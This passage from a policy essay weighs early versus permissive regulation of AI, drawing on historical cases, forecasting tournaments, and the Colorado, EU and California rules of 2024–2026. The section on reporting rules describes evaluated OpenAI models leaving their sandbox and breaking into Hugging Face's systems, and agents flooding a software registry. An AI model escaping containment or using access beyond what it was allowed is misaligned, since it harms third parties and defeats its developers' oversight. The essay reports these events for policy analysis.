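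The framework also depended on a forecast. Clinton predicted that online commerce would reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, at a time when the economist Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine. Thierer calls the policy a bet on the future and says Clinton's optimism proved justified. If so, the government foresaw the internet's importance rather well and chose light regulation partly for that reason.

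### Home taping and nuclear power

Winter and Bullock concede that two further cases support Thierer's side. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to settle a long dispute over copying music at home. Congress expected digital audio tape to become a standard household format. It required digital recorders to block copies of copies and imposed a levy of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media to compensate the music industry. Government estimates put the royalties at $188 million for the first two years. Consumers ignored digital tape, and in 2012 the fund paid out only $5.5 million, according to Bambauer (2024). In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from computer hard drives, which Congress had excluded.

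*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal definitions fail, attributes the outcome to Congress's "insufficient epistemic humility". Bambauer also finds a political cause. The computer industry was powerful enough to block a law that touched its products, and it consented to the Act only because they were excluded. The mistake did fairly little damage, since the Act missed the new technology and portable music players developed without its levy or copying controls. The FCC's licences did more harm because they covered too much, and so kept services off the market that consumers never knew they were missing.

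Nuclear power is a bigger concession. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably made reactors too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. That number depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules, which is very hard to estimate. American utilities also cancelled orders because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and many construction projects were badly managed. Still, if caution caused even a fraction of those deaths, it did serious harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody can trace a particular death from heart or lung disease to a licensing decision.

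### Thalidomide, leaded petrol and steamboats

Review before sale prevented much of the harm that thalidomide could have done in the United States. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Before it left the market in 1961 and 1962, it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before they sold it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application from September 1960, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more until the applicant gave up. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the country, which occurred partly because the applicant had already given trial tablets to more than 1,000 doctors.

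Kelsey first objected to thalidomide because the evidence had gaps, not because she foresaw the birth defects. She then read that British patients had developed nerve damage, and asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She needed expertise and the power to refuse, but much less foresight than Congress needed to write the home-taping law.

Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and several public-health researchers warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the wider population. In 1926 a surgeon general's committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the government mostly left to industry. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical adviser, maintained for decades that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product. Thierer proposes a similar burden of proof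 for AI.

The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in gasoline in 1973, and a complete ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 73 years after the fuel was first sold. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children, and that this exposure had lowered their IQs by a combined 824 million points. The restrictions worked, and average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, but they came too late for most of the people in that estimate.

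Thierer could fairly answer that the refinery deaths already made a compelling case, so his own rule would have let the government act in 1925. But those deaths proved only a danger to refinery workers. The harm to children was slow and spread over the whole population, and the companies best placed to study it had the most to lose if they found it.

In *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, Frazier argues that the United States has prospered by trying technologies first and regulating proven harms later. One of his main examples is the steamboat, which cut the upstream freight rate from New Orleans to Louisville from $5.00 per 100 pounds in 1815 to $0.25 in 1860. But steamboat boilers also exploded, and correction came late. Congress did not act until 1838, when it aimed its law at engineers instead of boilers, and 14 years of preventable deaths followed. Frazier says the evidence already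 pointed to the boilers, but the government lacked the institutional capacity to recognize it. He concludes that officials should measure harms while a technology spreads and write rules that they can revise, which is closer to Mittelsteadt's programme than to simply refraining from regulation.

Judging by these cases, society does not correct harmful products noticeably faster than bad rules. The FCC took 35 years to adopt Coase's proposal, and the government took 50 years to begin limiting lead in petrol. In both cases, an organised industry or agency benefited from the mistake.

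### What the cases cannot show

All of these examples are famous because of how they turned out. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* selects its cases to illustrate how rules fail, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of rules fail. Thalidomide, on the other side, has the same limitation. Either list could be extended, and Winter and Bullock themselves mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited ozone-destroying chemicals, as a successful intervention. A fair test would count the outcomes of all the early rules on new technologies and all the decisions not to regulate.

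The harms of restricting a technology are also harder to see than many of the harms of allowing it. Photographs of children harmed by thalidomide helped persuade Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and cost patients more than it saved them. Patients do not know that they have been harmed by the lack of a drug that nobody developed, so the historical record probably makes prior review look better than it is. When a technology's harm is diffuse, as with lead, the record is similarly biased in favour of permission.

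Comparing countries does not solve the problem. Thierer attributes much of America's lead over Europe in digital technology to its lighter rules. Winter and Bullock think regulation very likely contributed to Europe's stagnation but may not be the main cause. European companies also had less venture capital and had to sell across many languages and legal systems.

Finally, none of these harms threatened society's ability to correct them. Leaded petrol injured millions of people, but scientists could still measure the damage and the government could still ban the product. The cases therefore provide little evidence about an AI accident that disabled those institutions, and they can't show that such an accident is likely.

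### Forecasts of AI progress

Historical examples mostly involve officials and legislators. Forecasting tournaments test whether anyone else forecasts more accurately, and they record predictions in advance, which avoids picking cases by outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on these subjects, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

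By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
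| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four failures are not independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. But an earlier experiment had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

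The participants overestimated progress in carbon removal. The median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Progress therefore does not always outrun predictions. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so an agency that relies on a forecast would do better to ask many people than to trust one distinguished adviser.

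The people who were right about AI benchmarks disagreed about AI's dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show that either optimists or pessimists have better judgment.

### The predictions in the Mercatus papers

The writers who stress regulators' ignorance also made forecasts. The 2016 filing to the White House said that Hollywood's killer robots were "just that: fictional", and that real AI was much more benign. Thierer and colleagues repeated the point in 2017. The film robots are obviously fictional, and the longer paper acknowledges that some experts had made more realistic predictions of doom. But both documents use the remark to suggest that demands for early regulation come largely from science fiction, which is a judgment about how dangerous the technology would be.

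The 2017 paper predicted that most AI would remain "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades, and gave the example of trading software that could not suggest three Chinese restaurants nearby. It also described computers as inept at performing in musicals and at putting hospital patients at ease. The claim about musicals is still true, but the broader forecast held for only about six years. By then, general-purpose chatbots could discuss gold prices, recommend a restaurant and attempt to comfort a patient.

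The paper's economic forecasts erred in the other direction. It relied on market research that expected the global AI market to grow from $126 billion in 2015 to $3.1 trillion in 2024. It also cited a projection that AI in healthcare would grow from $634 million in 2014 to $6.6 trillion in 2021. The $6.6 trillion must be a slip for $6.6 billion, since it implies a ten-thousandfold increase. The authors warned that predictions are difficult and that technical obstacles or new discoveries could upset these forecasts, but they still used the projected benefits as a reason for restraint while treating many projected harms as speculation.

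Their discussion of jobs has the same imbalance. They point out that government reports from the 1970s and 1980s did not mention the software jobs that later paid so well, and infer that we cannot imagine the best jobs of the future either. The omission is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of mass unemployment, but not a reason to expect enough new jobs. They support that expectation separately, with two centuries of economic history.

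### Which policies need foresight

Poor foresight weakens some policies more than others. A law that regulates a particular device, like the home-taping Act, fails if people stop using the device. A permissive default has the advantage that officials don't have to guess what developers will build. However, they still have to expect that harms will become visible, that someone will connect them to the technology, and that the government will respond in time. Those expectations were wrong about leaded petrol for half a century.

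Underestimating AI progress is a problem for both approaches. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that organisations deploy AI based on forecasts that are consistently too low, while governance systems assume gradual change. Faster progress makes legal definitions obsolete sooner and leaves courts and agencies less time to notice a harm and respond. A defender of permissionless innovation could reply that faster progress also brings benefits sooner, which makes delay more harmful, and that a high score on a mathematics test is not a harm. Both points are correct. The forecasting record is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure there will be plenty of warning, but it does not show that a catastrophe will follow.

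A review like Frances Kelsey's of thalidomide would be harder to do for AI. Thalidomide was one drug with a few intended uses, and Kelsey could ask about its effects on a known group of patients. Someone reviewing a general-purpose model has to choose which of its thousands of possible uses to test, and that choice depends partly on a forecast of how people will use it.

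## AI laws and incidents from 2024 to 2026

Colorado and the European Union adopted broad AI laws in 2024, and both moved to change them before the main duties applied. In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model off the market without a law written for that purpose. A month later, an accident at OpenAI revealed gaps in the reporting rules that California and the EU had made in advance.

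### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, so companies would have had to do much of the compliance work before anyone complained.

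Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime". The law was due to take effect in February 2026, which left almost two years to improve it. A task force offered no concrete solutions in its January 2025 report. Attempts to amend the law during 2025 failed (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and a special session that August only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver writes that the technology industry was pressuring legislators, who also worried about the cost of implementation.

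Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Act in court. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the original Act never took effect.

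The table compares the two laws using Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Automated tools that use personal data and materially influence a consequential decision |
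| Duties before a decision | Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Technical documentation for the companies using the tool, and notice to consumers |
| Rights after an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Liability | Joint and several | Each company answers for its share of the fault |
| Start date | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

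The replacement therefore drops most of the preventive duties and keeps the remedies for people who receive an adverse decision. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must also give the company 60 days to correct it before suing.

Colorado published draft rules in October 2026 and said that enforcement would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and that the final rules will appear only shortly before companies must follow them. He asks for at least twelve months to comply.

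Thierer argues in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* that legislators rushed to regulate and then scrambled to repair their mistakes. His institute, R Street, makes the case at more length in *Colorado's AI law sparks regret*, published before the 2025 special session. It says Colorado regulated before studying what harms the products caused, although civil-rights and consumer-protection statutes already covered many of the risks. Colorado's attorney general called the law "problematic" and said it needed fixing.

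Others see the same events as ordinary lawmaking. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its results, which is close to Mittelsteadt's advice to regulate conduct rather than models. The new definition should also stay useful longer than the old one because it does not depend on the term "artificial intelligence".

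The case supports Thierer's view that legislators write poor rules when they act early, but it counts against his view that such rules persist. Colorado replaced this law within two years, before anyone had to comply. The delayed start probably helped, because companies had not yet reorganised around the law and so had little reason to defend it. But the repeal also took heavy lobbying, a lawsuit and federal intervention, which a less prominent law might not attract. Haste alone does not explain the original law's failure, since the legislature passed the replacement in under two weeks, after a committee had worked out the main changes.

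Nobody can say whether the impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away. An opinion article in The Colorado Sun (2026) cites an estimate that the Act put $5.5 billion of output and 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. The reasons for distrusting regulators' forecasts about AI apply equally to that estimate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes more ways to revise it than Colorado's does. The European Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year. It can change the high-risk list itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also adjust the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A full evaluation is due by August 2029 and every four years after that.

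In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026. None of the AI Act's built-in mechanisms for adjustment allowed this, so the Commission needed new legislation. Under the proposal, the duties would apply once technical standards were available, and no later than December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU bodies reached a political agreement on delay in May 2026, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists among the influences on Colorado's decision to replace its own AI law.

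The delay shows that legislators lacked foresight, mostly about the EU's own institutions. They had assumed that standards bodies would finish on time and that member states would promptly name enforcement authorities, but both fell behind. Postponing the duties was a sensible response, and in that limited sense it was adaptation, but it was not based on evidence about how the duties affect safety or innovation, because companies had not yet had to follow them.

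The Act's treatment of general-purpose models is better evidence about technological foresight. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for particular purposes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators added separate duties for the models underlying such systems. They corrected their mistake before the law passed, but the two parts fit together badly, as the OpenAI incident later showed.

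Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The year between these dates gave providers and the Commission time to learn. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its powers well.

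### The order against Anthropic

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model that writes complex code and finds software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

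The government never published the order or its legal basis. Lawyers think the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, officials can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it a private letter, as they have done for sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this basis plausible but says it is far from clear that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user never receives the model itself. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

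The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the finding as narrow and said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

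In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what the company had changed. The order also affected allies such as the EU, which had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

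Thierer objected to the order even though he disagrees with Anthropic's views on regulation. He and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had earlier opposed a proposal for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Thierer and Chilson (2026) argue that unexplained orders are worse than licensing because a company cannot know what will trigger one. They expect developers to hold back new models as a result, and they worry that the episode will make formal licensing look attractive by comparison.

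John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts more of the blame on missing institutions. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he writes that the government has no reliable way to measure a frontier model's risk and no agreed procedure for acting on it. He says the reported vulnerability was also present in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. He proposes that experts score risks by severity, as they already do for software flaws, and that the government decide in advance how to respond to each level. He also wants independent audits, agency access to models before release, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

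These two readings are compatible, and Winter and Bullock anticipated much of both when they warned that an unprepared government would probably overreact. Their warning does not fit this case perfectly, though. Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, so officials had already seen the model. This access did not prevent the dispute, because nobody had settled how serious a weakness had to be before the government would act.

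Better expertise would not have helped if the motive was political. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Published standards and a right of appeal would offer some protection against politically motivated orders.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted without seeing its evidence. One would expect a quick reversal whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger or there had never been much danger. The case does show that the government can regulate AI without an AI statute. Alarmed officials used a general power that Congress had designed for other purposes, before there was any public evidence of harm. If the government can abandon a permissive default by private letter, that default is less predictable than it looks.

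### Reporting the OpenAI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The laws then in force did not make clear whom OpenAI had to tell.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. METR (2026) summarises the law alongside New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Neither of those two laws helped in July, because New York's takes effect only in January 2027 and Illinois had only just adopted its own.

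SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical incident. Three require physical harm or, in one case, at least $1 billion in damage, and the break-in apparently caused neither. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That exclusion is probably narrower than KQED suggests, because METR reads it as applying only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring skill at hacking. The incident most likely fell outside the law even if the exclusion did not apply.

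OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, though it may not have been legally required to. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But its definition of a serious incident comes from the part of the law on AI systems, and covers events such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

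The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this covers an internal evaluation, particularly of a model it never intended to sell, like the one mainly responsible for the break-in. One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's computers arguably meets that description, even if nobody planned it. Another is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Some legal authors hold that developers must follow the Act throughout their work on any model they plan to sell in the EU, even though regulators can enforce it only after release.

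The Institute for Law & AI favours the broader reading because the duty is meant to inform regulators of dangers they cannot see. Its argument is persuasive about the law's purpose but weaker on its wording, and companies may not adopt this reading voluntarily. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages.

Both laws were recent, yet read literally, neither covered one of the first major incidents of the kind they were meant to reveal. Thierer could cite this as proof that early rules aim at the wrong dangers, but these rules failed because they required too little, and the remedies he prefers would also be hard to use here. A victim cannot sue over an intrusion it has not traced to a developer. Prosecutors could try the federal computer-crime statute, but courts would first have to decide difficult questions about intent when an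 AI agent, rather than a person, broke in.

California has begun to revise its law with an executive order that tells state agencies to recommend a new definition covering such incidents. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its proposal would let the emergency office add new categories by regulation. It would also apply the duty to all of a developer's models, because more efficient training will soon produce dangerous models below the law's computing threshold. These would still be ex ante rules, but officials could correct them without waiting for the legislature.

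The frequency of such incidents is still unknown. By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Other developers may have had none, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

### Divisions among advocates of light regulation

Writers who oppose heavy regulation now disagree about what should replace it for frontier models. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, supports independent verification. In the framework he published that year, the government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers, and could withdraw that authority from bodies that did the job badly. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

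Ball's design addresses the knowledge problem by letting several bodies try different standards, so no single agency would have to know the best one in advance. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body, so the government would still need enough expertise to recognise lax certification. The legal protection also reduces the pressure that liability puts on developers, though this matters least for catastrophic harms, which developers could not pay for anyway.

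Bailey would go further and create a national standard for independent audits. Illinois has already made such audits mandatory, and he expects more states to write their own rules if Congress does nothing.

Thierer and Chilson want Congress to pass a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and transparent procedures, run by civilian authorities rather than the military. They ask for more here than in the 2017 checklist, which relied mainly on existing law. They still reject licensing before release, and they suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would favour it over competitors. They do not say whether developers would have to test their models, or who could order a model withdrawn and on what evidence.

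R Street also wants a federal law that would let states regulate how their residents use AI in particular settings, but not how companies develop it. The best argument for this is that a single large state can in effect set rules for the whole country, so its mistakes affect other states too. But Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge also favours letting several governments try different rules, and Congress would find it harder to learn which rules work if it stopped states from trying them.
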